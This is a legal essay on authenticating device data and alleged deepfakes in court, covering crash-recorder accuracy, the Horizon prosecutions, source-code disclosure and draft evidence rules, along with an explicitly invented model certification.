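The plaintiffs in *Magee v. Noe*, a 2023 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, seemed to have stronger evidence. A tractor-trailer had hit a UPS delivery truck on a highway in April 2019. The UPS driver, Christopher Magee, testified that he had been in the right-hand lane for about half a mile. The other driver said that the UPS truck had been standing in the median and pulled across in front of him. UPS had a table of its truck's position, speed and braking that could help show which account was right.

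UPS supplied the table with a two-page disclaimer in which its legal department warned that the company's own tests had found "performance tolerances" that undermined the data's accuracy. When asked whether the data was reliable, UPS said it did not know. Its telematics manager then signed an affidavit that identified the truck and the date and described how the company had stored, searched and downloaded the data. A company lawyer signed a second affidavit describing the disclaimer as standard.

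The judge held that neither affidavit met Rule 902(13), because neither man had attested that the system was accurate. He found no controlling authority on how much proof of accuracy the rule requires, but he held that it requires some. The affidavits also failed under Rule 902(11), which would have been easier to satisfy. Fifth Circuit precedent does not require a records witness to attest to accuracy, and it accepts certificates that track the wording of the business-records rule. If UPS routinely kept this data, three sentences saying so might have authenticated it.

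Ressel gave the court a reason to believe her system's output, although the telematics manager surely knew more about his system than she knew about hers. His affidavit explained only how the file had reached the lawyers. A proponent with an affidavit like his should add the result of a test, even a simple one.

The defendants' victory in *Magee* was limited. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi left the plaintiffs free to authenticate the data at trial and let their crash expert rely on the same table in testimony. Because the expert had also used the crash report, witness testimony and a site inspection, the judge treated doubts about the data as a question of how much weight the testimony deserved. Rule 703 allows an expert to rely on inadmissible data if others in the field reasonably would. So even if an opponent defeats a certification, an expert may still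 present conclusions based on the data.

### Where the stricter language comes from

The broadest statement of what a proponent must prove comes from the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a case in which nobody disputed authenticity. The defendant claimed that border agents had crossed into Mexico by mistake and arrested him there. An agent had recorded the coordinates of the arrest on a handheld GPS device, and the government showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border.

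The defendant objected only that the tack was hearsay. The judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth, got an identical tack, and concluded that the program had placed it, so it was not hearsay. A tack that someone had placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. The court added that if the defendant had objected to authentication, the government would have had to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy" through testimony from a programmer or regular user, or through judicial notice. That remark was unnecessary to the decision, but a federal court in Louisiana relied on it in 2020 when it considered Google Earth screenshots of a plaintiff's roof.

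*United States v. Gogic* (2025) applied a similarly demanding approach to messages from an encrypted platform. The government asked a federal judge in New York for a blanket ruling that its spreadsheets of the messages, allegedly decrypted and organised with AI, were admissible. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* recounts that she refused because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. Capra, the rules committee's drafter, has since suggested that the court arguably erred by treating reliability as a question of authenticity. That criticism does not apply to the missing proof of origin, which is a matter of authenticity on anyone's view. A spreadsheet is also several steps removed from the messages, and the party offering it should account for each step.

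The best-known test of wearable data in a state court is *State v. Dabate*. Connecticut prosecutors charged Richard Dabate with murdering his wife in 2015. He said an intruder had killed her, but her Fitbit recorded her moving after the time he gave for the killing. The trial judge admitted the data after a hearing on its scientific reliability, a jury convicted Dabate in 2022, and the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2025.

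The prosecution needed the device to be right only about whether the wearer was moving and roughly when. A more precise claim needs stronger proof. Levy and Haried give the example of "a Fitbit's calculation of velocity at the time of a collision", for which a judge might not accept a short, conclusory affidavit.

### How often courts discuss the rule

Judges seldom write about Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that a search of Westlaw and Lexis for "901(b)(9)" found only 19 relevant federal opinions between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026. Twelve were civil and seven criminal. Of the 19 opinions, 12 found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible, and the other seven excluded it or held that the trial court should have.

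In the written opinions, only two proponents had relied on the rule, and the essay's figures imply that both succeeded. Opponents raised it in eight cases, often to argue that the proponent should have used it. Thirteen opinions also mentioned a witness with knowledge, and only three mentioned no alternative to the rule.

The sample reveals little about everyday practice, as the essay acknowledges. If the parties agree that a record is authentic, or the judge admits it without a written ruling, the databases will contain no opinion on it. The search also misses opinions in which a judge weighed a machine's accuracy without citing the rule by number, so 12 out of 19 is not a success rate. Electric scales and blood-pressure monitors, the devices Capra wanted to protect by keeping the rule, may be absent only because nobody argues about them.

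### Would repeal leave a gap?

Imwinkelried criticizes the rule for putting a question of reliability into a test of authenticity, and his criticism fits *Magee* well. The affidavits identified the truck, the date and the source of the data. If authentication means showing that an item is what its proponent claims, the affidavits showed most of what was required, and accuracy was a separate issue.

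What a proponent must support under Rule 901 depends on what "claims" means. Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, distinguishes two readings: the proponent must support either every fact on which the item's relevance depends or, as he prefers, only what they actually claim about the item. He illustrates the difference with *People v. Walker*, a California murder case in which the court admitted pictures of guns as "gun photos found on defendant's phone", without proof that any of the guns was the murder weapon or even real. He finds that most courts take the first reading, usually without acknowledging that there is a choice.

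On Johnson's reading, a UPS witness could authenticate the table only as the data that the company's system held for that truck. But the plaintiffs could not have limited a Rule 902(13) certification to that claim, because the rule itself requires "an accurate result". Repealing Rule 901(b)(9) alone would not remove that requirement, which defeated the certification in *Magee*.

In reply to Imwinkelried, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* recommends leaving that rule alone for now, because some data would otherwise escape any check on accuracy. Without the rule, an ordinary user could authenticate a tracker's output as a witness with knowledge, without offering evidence that the tracker works. Rule 702 would help only if the judge decided that the evidence called for specialised knowledge, and courts have admitted device data through lay witnesses. The first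 version of draft Rule 707 would have covered "machine-generated evidence" generally, but the May 2026 version covers only the products of AI, so data from phones, trackers and vehicles now falls outside it.

The federal rules contain no general reliability test for evidence, as Capra has pointed out, but that is a weak argument against a special check for device data, because the opponent can cross-examine an unreliable eyewitness and cannot cross-examine a tracker. A better objection to the reply is that the existing check is feeble. It requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the result accurate, one trial run can satisfy it, and it does nothing if the opponent makes a different objection, as in *Lizarraga-Tirado*. Imwinkelried is right about where accuracy belongs, but the committee should write a replacement for ordinary devices before it repeals Rule 901(b)(9).

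### A model certification

The investigator and the crash analyst should sign separate certificates for the speed log, because the investigator knows how the data was extracted from the car and the analyst knows how the module measures speed. The names, dates and test results in this model are invented.

| Signer and sentence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| **Investigator:** "I have copied data from about 200 crash modules since 2015." | None; it shows that the signer is qualified |
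| "On 3 March at 10:20 I removed this module from the car at the tow yard and photographed its serial number and the car's identification number." | Origin: which car |
| "The module held one crash event, stored at ignition cycle 4,112. The counter stood at 4,113 when I copied the data." | Origin: which crash |
| "At 14:05 I imaged the module through a write blocker and recorded the SHA-256 value in Annex A, which begins 9c41e07a." | Integrity |
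| "On 2 November I hashed the file marked Exhibit 4 and obtained the same value." | Integrity |
| **Analyst:** "I am a mechanical engineer and have tested speed recording in this type of module for nine years." | None; it shows that the signer is qualified |
| "The module counts pulses from the wheel sensors and calculates speed from the count and a stored tyre size." | Reliability |
| "The car's tyres matched the stored size, and the log shows the brakes off at the reading of 71 miles per hour." | Reliability |
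| "On 20 October I drove the same model over a measured mile six times, at 40 to 75 miles per hour. Every stored speed was within 1 mile per hour of the measured speed." | Reliability |
| "I produced the table in Exhibit 5 from a copy of Exhibit 4, with the same SHA-256 value, using version 3.2 of the decoding program. I checked ten readings against the raw data." | Integrity and reliability of the printed table |
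| "For these reasons, the process that generated Exhibit 5 produces an accurate result." | Reliability, in the words of Rule 902(13) |
| **Each signer:** "I give no opinion on who was driving or what caused the collision." | Inference, which the certificate leaves to other evidence |
| "I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct. Executed on 5 November." | None; it meets the formal requirement of 28 U.S.C. § 1746 |

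The investigator's certificate follows Rule 902(14), with the details of origin added, and the analyst's follows Rule 902(13). The sentence about decoding is easy to forget, but it is needed because the jury will see a table that a program made from the raw image. The hash identifies only the raw image, so a fault in that program would leave the hash unchanged.

The opponent's best target is the test drive, because the analyst drove another car of the same model as the one that crashed. In a prosecution, the certificate's description of that drive would also invite a Confrontation Clause objection. Levy and Haried defend Rule 902(13) certificates partly by arguing that they report checks somebody made when building or installing the system, before there was any case. The analyst ran this test for the trial, so a prosecutor should take it out of the certificate and call the analyst to testify.

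## Testing whether the device was accurate

The first driver can accept that the speed log is authentic and still argue that the recorded speed of 71 is wrong. The analyst ran the test drives at steady speeds in another car, so the driver's expert needs a reason why the module in this car might have been less accurate.

### Where measurements go wrong

Calibration means comparing a device with a known standard and correcting any difference. Devices drift afterwards, so the most useful checks are the last one before the event and the first one after it. If the device passed both, drift is an unlikely explanation for an odd reading. The opponent should also ask how the technician did the check. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court excluded results from breath-test machines that a police sergeant had calibrated without a required thermometer check. The lapse put more than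 20,000 tests in doubt, even though every printout could have been authentic.

A device also misses whatever happens between its readings. A recorder that samples the brake twice a second may not record a quick tap on the pedal. Clock error matters most when a party combines two records, for example to argue that a driver was typing a message at the moment of impact. If an examiner finds that a dashboard camera's clock is four minutes fast on the day of collection, the error may have been smaller on the day of the crash.

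A sensor's placement can change what it measures. A phone sliding across a seat records its own movement as well as the car's, and a loose watch may fail to detect the wearer's pulse. A crash module avoids this problem because it is bolted to the car's structure. Like most modern devices, though, it runs firmware (built-in software) that the manufacturer may be able to update. A test of the current version proves little about an older one, so the expert should find out which version was running on the day of the incident, then look for recalls, service bulletins and error logs that mention it.

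Even a well-tested device can be wrong outside the conditions of the test. The analyst's drives support the last reading before braking, which the car recorded at a speed within the tested range. They offer much less support for the later readings, because wheels can slip under hard braking.

### What the crash-recorder rule guarantees

Event data recorders, the crash recorders in cars, are among the better-regulated sources of sensor evidence. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set uniform requirements for their accuracy, storage and survivability in *Event Data Recorders* (2006), which became Part 563 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 563 sets minimum standards for most light vehicles that have a recorder, but doesn't require manufacturers to fit one. A 2024 amendment increased the required recording length, and NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders*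 (2026) delayed that change.

| Data element | Current minimum | New minimum | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-indicated speed | Last 5 seconds, 2 readings a second | Last 20 seconds, 10 readings a second | 1 km/h either way |
| Throttle or accelerator position | Same as speed | Same as speed | 5 per cent either way |
| Brake on or off | Same as speed | Same as speed | None stated |
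| Forward change in speed during the crash | Up to 250 milliseconds, 100 readings a second | Unchanged | 10 per cent either way |
| Driver's seat belt; airbag warning lamp | One reading, 1 second before the crash | Unchanged | None stated |

Recorders must also store airbag deployment times, the ignition cycle, the number of impacts and whether the file is complete. The standard covers other elements, such as steering and anti-lock braking, only if the manufacturer chooses to record them.

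The new minimum will apply to a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles built from September 2028, and to all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have another year. Courts will therefore see five-second recordings for many years, although NHTSA's own research found that these often miss critical manoeuvres in junction crashes. The longer recording may be incomplete if the crash cuts the electricity, because the car holds the data in temporary memory and needs enough reserve power to save it. An opponent should check whether the "complete file recorded" entry is "yes".

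The permitted speed error is one kilometre per hour, or about 0.6 miles per hour, so a logged speed of 71 means an indicated speed between 70.4 and 71.6. That margin won't help a driver accused of exceeding a limit of 45. If state law makes it a more serious offence to exceed the limit by 25 miles per hour, the threshold for that offence is 70. The whole range is above 70, so the prosecutor appears to have proved that the driver exceeded the threshold.

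But the tolerance applies to the speed indicated by the car's own system, which can differ from the speed over the ground. Suppose the module calculates speed using a tyre radius of 330 millimetres, but wear has reduced the radius to 324. The smaller wheel turns more often in each mile, so the module reads too high. The corrected speed is 71 × 324/330, or 69.7 miles per hour, and the same tolerance now gives a range from 69.1 to 70.3. The log no longer proves the more serious offence, although it still proves speeding by a wide margin. The analyst certified that the car's tyres matched the stored size, but someone should also have measured the tread, because a worn tyre has the same size printed on it as a new one.

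Part 563 is much less strict about time than about speed. A reading labelled one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself. At 71 miles per hour, a car covers about 104 feet in a second, so an analyst who uses the labels to work out where the car was when the other driver pulled out could be wrong by about that distance. The permitted speed error adds less than two feet over two seconds. Under the amended rule, taking ten readings a second will narrow the gaps between readings from about 52 feet to 10, but the timing tolerance is unchanged. Skid marks or video may show the car's position more accurately than the log.

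These are minimum standards, and a given recorder may exceed them. Compliance concerns a recorder's design, so it doesn't prove that the module in a particular car was working.

### Reliance by experts

In a February 2026 letter about draft Rule 707, the US Justice Department wrote that a crash analyst can download a recorder's data and reconstruct the accident, but generally can't explain how the device created the data or why it is reliable (meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Doctors likewise interpret heart traces, scans and oxygen readings without being able to explain how the machines work. Hospital records staff, who know even less about the machines, often authenticate the printouts.

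The department argues that courts can accept these devices because professionals use them widely and their reliability is commonly accepted. Requiring a second expert on a device's internals would raise the cost of ordinary cases, and the right witness may work for a manufacturer with no part in the dispute. The department also warns in its letter that a shrewd lawyer "could find complexity in the simplest of things". As the country's largest litigator, it would bear much of the cost, but the concern is fair because a patient suing a hospital would face the same expense in proving that a heart monitor worked.

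Widespread reliance is good evidence of accuracy when users would notice mistakes. A nurse who sees an alarming oxygen reading can look at the patient and try another finger. But drivers never see what a crash recorder stores, and analysts usually look at it only after a crash, when the true speed is in dispute. Thousands of analysts could rely on a faulty recorder without noticing the fault, unless they ran crash tests with independent instruments.

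Even daily use may not reveal an error that affects only some people. Pulse oximeters, which the department gives as an example of an accepted device, estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared them with blood tests in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At one hospital, among patients whose oximeter showed 92 to 96 per cent, the blood test found a level below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of Black patients and 3.6 per cent of white patients. Doctors had relied on the devices for decades. In a malpractice case about a Black patient, the devices' general acceptance would be a poor answer to an objection based on those figures.

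Courts should therefore accept an established device without special proof until the opponent gives a specific reason for doubt, such as worn tyres, a recalled part or use outside the tested range. The proponent should then have to answer that doubt with a test or a record of one. Most cases would avoid the cost the department fears. This works only if the opponent can get enough information to find a specific reason, and English law shows what happens when they can't.

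### England's presumption and the Horizon prosecutions

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the opponent shows that it may not have been, the party relying on the computer's evidence must prove that it was. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the rule as "the computer is always right" until someone shows otherwise.

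Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to put the burden on the party offering a computer-produced document. That party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault hadn't affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the test had become hard to meet as systems grew more complex, and that it missed a main cause of error, people entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the common-law presumption replaced it in 2000.

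Meanwhile the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting, often with Horizon's figures as the main evidence of a loss. In a 2019 civil judgment, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the others by statute in 2024.

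The presumption and failures of disclosure both contributed to what went wrong. A sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, but Fujitsu held the error records, and the Post Office failed to disclose material that cast doubt on the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that evidence to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. Prosecutors' duties of disclosure should have solved this problem, but prosecutors breached them.

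Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective prove that a shop's tills were working, because she was familiar with them. The Post Office could have met that standard with a witness from Fujitsu, and it did call Fujitsu staff to defend Horizon in some trials. A rule about which side must first give evidence that the computer was working does little good if the witness is wrong and the error log is not disclosed.

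### Where English reform stands

The government's call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, proposed to reform the rule for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not the rule for evidence that a device merely captures or records. The Ministry of Justice put breathalyser readouts in the second group, along with photographs and text messages. That is hard to defend, because a breath tester calculates its result from sensor signals and its program can contain mistakes. The speed given by a crash recorder raises the same difficulty. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, instead proposed different levels of scrutiny, with a separate tier for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It also proposed shifting the burden to the prosecution.

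Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law sooner through the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Amendment 21 would have abolished the presumption. Courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This is close to the approach recommended above for established devices because it requires proof only where there is a real dispute. Baroness Kidron asked in the debate how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. The amendment left that question to rules of court.

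Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment in March 2026, after the minister indicated she would use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, read out comparisons the minister had sent him. According to these, a party in France must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols. He observed that criminal courts in those countries had not ground to a halt.

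The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) approved draft changes in May for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. The draft covers hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, a narrower subject than the presumption. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made at the end of June, left the hearsay rules unchanged. So the presumption was still in force in mid-2026, more than a year after the consultation closed.

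### Getting the source code and error logs

Source code is the program as its developers wrote it, and reviewing it can reveal mistakes that ordinary tests miss. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger. Draeger and the defendants each had a software company examine the code. The machine normally compared two breath samples and required a third if they differed too much. The review revealed a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program tries to store more data than it has room for. It could make the final result wrong when there was a third sample, so a technician could have run many two-sample tests without triggering it.

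The court still found the machine generally reliable. It ordered a correction to the program and a method for recalculating the affected results, and required prosecutors to disclose recent calibration records. The review therefore helped a small group of defendants and gave the rest better evidence that the machine worked.

Other courts have asked for a reason before ordering disclosure. In *State v. Underdahl* (2009), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered requests from two drivers for the code of a different breath tester. It upheld disclosure for the driver who had filed, among other things, a report on defects in the New Jersey machine's code, and refused it for the other, who had offered nothing to show why the code mattered. Requiring a reason keeps lawyers from demanding code in every drink-driving case, but it puts the first person to challenge a device in the position of the sub-postmasters,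 who could not get evidence of a fault without already having some. A court can reduce this problem by ordering disclosure of error logs first, and of code only if the logs give a reason to examine it.

Manufacturers commonly object that their code is a trade secret. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge limit how a party reveals such secrets, for example by allowing only named experts to read the code on an isolated computer. If the manufacturer is not a party, Rule 45 lets the judge quash a subpoena for a trade secret, or order disclosure under specified conditions if the requesting party shows a substantial need. A defendant in a federal prosecution may have more trouble getting the code, because Criminal Rule 16 requires the government to disclose only what it possesses or controls, and it may never have had the code.

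The trade-secret objection is much stronger against a request for the whole program than against a request for calibration records, version histories and lists of known faults, which rarely reveal how to copy the device. Those records are also cheaper to review and usually more useful. For example, Horizon's error records would have helped a sub-postmaster's lawyer more than millions of lines of code that the defence could not afford to review.

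The first driver's expert may not need the manufacturer's code. The expert can measure the tyres, then connect a matching module with the same firmware to a test bench and feed it the wheel signals a car would produce at known speeds, including during hard braking. Using a matching module protects the original, whose memory the test could overwrite. If the test module records the right speeds, the first driver has few grounds left to dispute the recorded speed of 71.

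## Answering the claim that a record is fabricated

The first driver might stop disputing the wheel sensors and claim that the evidence against him is fake. He would have difficulty claiming this about the speed log, because the investigator copied it directly from a module that his own expert can copy again. He could more easily claim it about a video. Suppose the injured driver also offers a clip from a passing motorist's dashboard camera showing the first driver's car running a red light, and the first driver says that somebody made the clip with AI.

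A party who claims that a video is fabricated may be right. It could be a deepfake, which is a realistic image, video or sound recording made with AI to show something that never happened. Or the video may be genuine, and the party may be exploiting jurors' awareness of deepfakes. Lawyers call that tactic the deepfake defence, and they call the benefit a dishonest party gets from general doubt the liar's dividend. Demanding more proof of every video would keep out some fakes, but also genuine recordings whose owners can't afford an expert.

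### Two fabrications and how they came to light

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted videos of a witness supporting their case. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two of them with a genuine video of the same witness. In the suspect videos, the voice was monotone, the face lacked expression and the lips did not match the words. One video's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the file, listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, although the plaintiffs' account required an iPhone 15 or later. Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction. The May 2026 meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quote her ruling and press coverage of the case.

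She suspected other exhibits too, but wrote that she lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to test them. The fakes she caught were crude. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin call the video "incredibly primitive" and show a more convincing version that they made with a popular consumer model.

In a Texas case that did more damage, a confidential informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The details emerged in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in *United States v. Hernandez*. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that nobody has shown that generative AI produced the material, and nothing on the public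 record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it. The docket of the dismissed case contains no ruling on authenticity, so a search of court decisions would not have found the fabrication. The rules committee learned of it because a judge mentioned it in a survey.

### What each side must show now

Under Rule 901, the injured driver needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the clip shows this junction on that evening. If the first driver replies that the clip might be a deepfake and offers nothing more, most courts will admit it.

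The leading example is *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in October 2026. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never recovered the device that recorded it. The defence lawyer cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court held that details like those the woman recognised can authenticate a video without testimony from anyone who filmed or witnessed the events, and that speculation does not raise a genuine question about authenticity.

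New York's highest court was more suspicious in *Matter of M.S.*, a family case decided four to three in February 2026. The videos appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child in a room with furniture matching that in the real room. The majority called matching such details "a more suspect form of authentication", because fakes usually start from real pictures of real places. It also noted that a party who had held the videos had technical skills. Judge Singas objected in dissent that any litigant could now call a video a "deepfake" and force the other side to hire an expert.

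The majority was right about the furniture, because anyone with a photograph of a room can put that room in a fake. But a tattoo could be faked the same way, and a court that discounted every such detail would leave a victim who has only a copy with almost no way to authenticate it. Technical skill is weak evidence of fabrication now that faking an image takes so little of it. Asking whether that party had suitable source pictures and a reason to use them would have been more useful.

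A specific claim of fabrication should be answered with evidence that addresses it. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing over an encounter with casino security in Las Vegas claimed that someone had inserted deepfake speech into the footage, citing a 2.44-second jolt in the picture. A police systems administrator declared that the department could not add sound or images to its recordings, and a forensic analyst vouched for the casino's files. The plaintiff did not rebut this evidence, and the judge rejected his claim.

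The existing rules work less well when the opponent has good evidence of fabrication, because the proponent's burden stays low. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal court in Virginia held a hearing on an allegedly faked telephone call and found the recording authentic because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Capra observed that a good voice clone could fool that witness.

### What draft Rule 901(c) would change

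Under Capra's draft Rule 901(c), a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If that party succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic for it to be admissible.

Suppose the first driver shows that the traffic light in the clip is of a type the city removed from that junction a year before the crash. A reasonable jury could conclude that the clip is fake, which satisfies the first step. The injured driver must now persuade the judge that the clip is more likely than not genuine. A 40 per cent chance that it is genuine would therefore not be enough to admit it, although the same chance could have been enough for the log from the tow yard.

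The draft would also apply to items with a written certification under Rule 902, and it would require the opponent to give reasonable notice before trial. According to the committee note, a witness's familiarity with a voice or a place will not ordinarily satisfy the second step. The note relies on courts' existing powers to deal with lawyers who merely tell jurors that nothing can be trusted. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), for example, the Fourth Circuit approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case.

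Some scholars see no need for a new rule. The law professor Edward Cheng argues that if fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and look instead to the credibility of whoever presents them. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argued in 2020 that courts already had sufficient tools, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so. Capra replies that many jurors will be fooled before their expectations adjust, and that a general distrust of video does not help anyone tell a real one from a fake. *Amyda* shows that courts can dismiss a bare claim of fabrication without a new rule. But Capra has the better argument about the second step, because Rule 901 does not demand stronger proof from the proponent when the claim has substance.

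The draft covers only generative AI, partly to protect ordinary tools such as sharpening filters, and Capra accepts that it may therefore cover too little. An opponent can often show that a video is false without knowing what software made it. The traffic light in the example proves that the clip is wrong but not that AI made it, since an editor could have produced it by hand. The committee should let evidence of fabrication by any digital means satisfy the first step. Even with that change, the draft also would not have prevented the Texas indictment, because Rule 1101 exempts grand juries from nearly all the rules of evidence.

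The other weakness is access to evidence. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant who said wiretap recordings were false asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. A federal court in California refused because the government would be able to authenticate the recordings and he could argue to the jury that they were fabricated. Under the draft, a defendant in his position might lose that chance and still be unable to get the evidence the first step requires. Judges should therefore order disclosure of the original file and device on a weaker showing than that step requires, such as an unexplained gap or a missing original.

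### What federal judges reported

The draft was still a working document in October 2026, partly because the committee doubted that the problem was common enough to need a rule. In January, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, had surveyed federal judges about how often it arose. Of the 931 judges who responded (45 per cent), only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or sound recording before them as a deepfake. Ten of them saw one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one saw two, and four saw three or four, for a total of 24 to 28.

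These figures count objections, so they include baseless ones and miss fakes that nobody noticed. They also leave out state courts, which hear most family cases and requests for protective orders.

Of the 905 judges who had never handled a challenge, 745 (82 per cent) would require the challenger to make an initial showing. Of the 679 who described that showing, 42 per cent wanted minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35 per cent would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3 per cent would insist on an expert. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes that the judges' views align closely with the draft. That overstates the agreement, because an argument without evidence would fail the draft's first step. Judges who had handled a challenge were also less demanding, since only eight of the 17 who answered had required an initial showing.

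Judges who had faced a challenge also differed from those who had not on whether to amend the rules. Five of the 15 who had faced one favoured an amendment, compared with 55 per cent of those who had not. Fifteen is a small group, but their answers suggest that the challenges so far have been manageable.

### Duties on lawyers and guidance for judges

Louisiana has tried to stop fabricated evidence before it reaches the judge. Since August 2025, article 371 of its Code of Civil Procedure has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated violates the article by offering it without disclosing this. The rule gives lawyers a reason to ask a client for the original phone instead of a screenshot. It would not have helped in *Mendones*, where the plaintiffs represented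 themselves, and Heaton and colleagues say that self-represented litigants currently account for most of the problem.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published guidance on digital media evidence on 20 October 2026. The guidance creates no new law. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that a claim of fabrication needs its own evidence, such as unexplained edits, gaps in a file's history, a missing original or a reason to fabricate. The Council advises judges to ask who is vouching for a recording and to notice cautious phrases such as "I have no reason to doubt it", which may mean the witness merely received the file.

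The guidance also warns that storage logs, like hashes, cannot show that a file's content was real to begin with. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) describes the Canada Evidence Act as presuming that electronic evidence is authentic and accurate if the system storing it was working properly. The warning matters in Canada because a phone that works properly can still store a deepfake.

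Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed going further. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the proposed rule would presume material inadmissible once a court finds that it is undisclosed AI-generated content. The presumption would simplify the ruling on admissibility, but the court would first face the harder task of making that finding.

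### Why a detector cannot settle the matter

A detector is a program that looks for traces of AI generation in a file and usually returns a score. OpenAI told the US judiciary on 15 October 2026 that science may never find a dependable detection method, even if the technology keeps improving, according to Epoch Times' *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026). Meta and OpenAI both warned that deepfakes could create difficulties for US courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

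Results outside the laboratory support that caution. Maura Grossman co-directs a Canadian team building a free detector for courts, which combines the results of several algorithms to judge whether a file is AI-generated. *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026) reports that Grossman has tried it in two real situations, and both times the algorithms' results conflicted too much to be useful. Heaton and colleagues explain that detectors can score well on clean test files but fail on real ones, especially after someone has applied a filter, and that developers often have to recalibrate them when a new generator appears.

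Even an accurate detector can mislead a court if most of the files it checks are genuine. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine files, and that 1 file in 100 is fake. Of 10,000 files, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine files. Only 95 of the 590 flagged files are fake, so a flagged file has about a 16 per cent chance of being fake.

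| Files that are fake before testing | Chance that a flagged file is fake | Chance that an unflagged file is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |

The result depends heavily on the first column, and nobody knows the right figure for evidence in court. If the only reason to doubt the red-light clip is that deepfakes exist, the figure should be low. The clip is then probably genuine even if it is flagged, so a flag alone should not satisfy the first step of draft Rule 901(c). If the opponent has already shown that the traffic light is wrong, the starting figure is much higher and a flag adds useful support.

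The tool can also make more errors on files like the one in dispute than on the developer's test files. If heavy compression reduced the detection rate to 70 per cent and raised the false alarm rate to 30 per cent, the 16 per cent would fall to about 2 per cent. For the same reason, a score of "86 per cent fake" is not the probability that this file is fake. The party relying on the score should call an expert who can give the tool's error rates on similar files and say whether compression or editing could explain the result.

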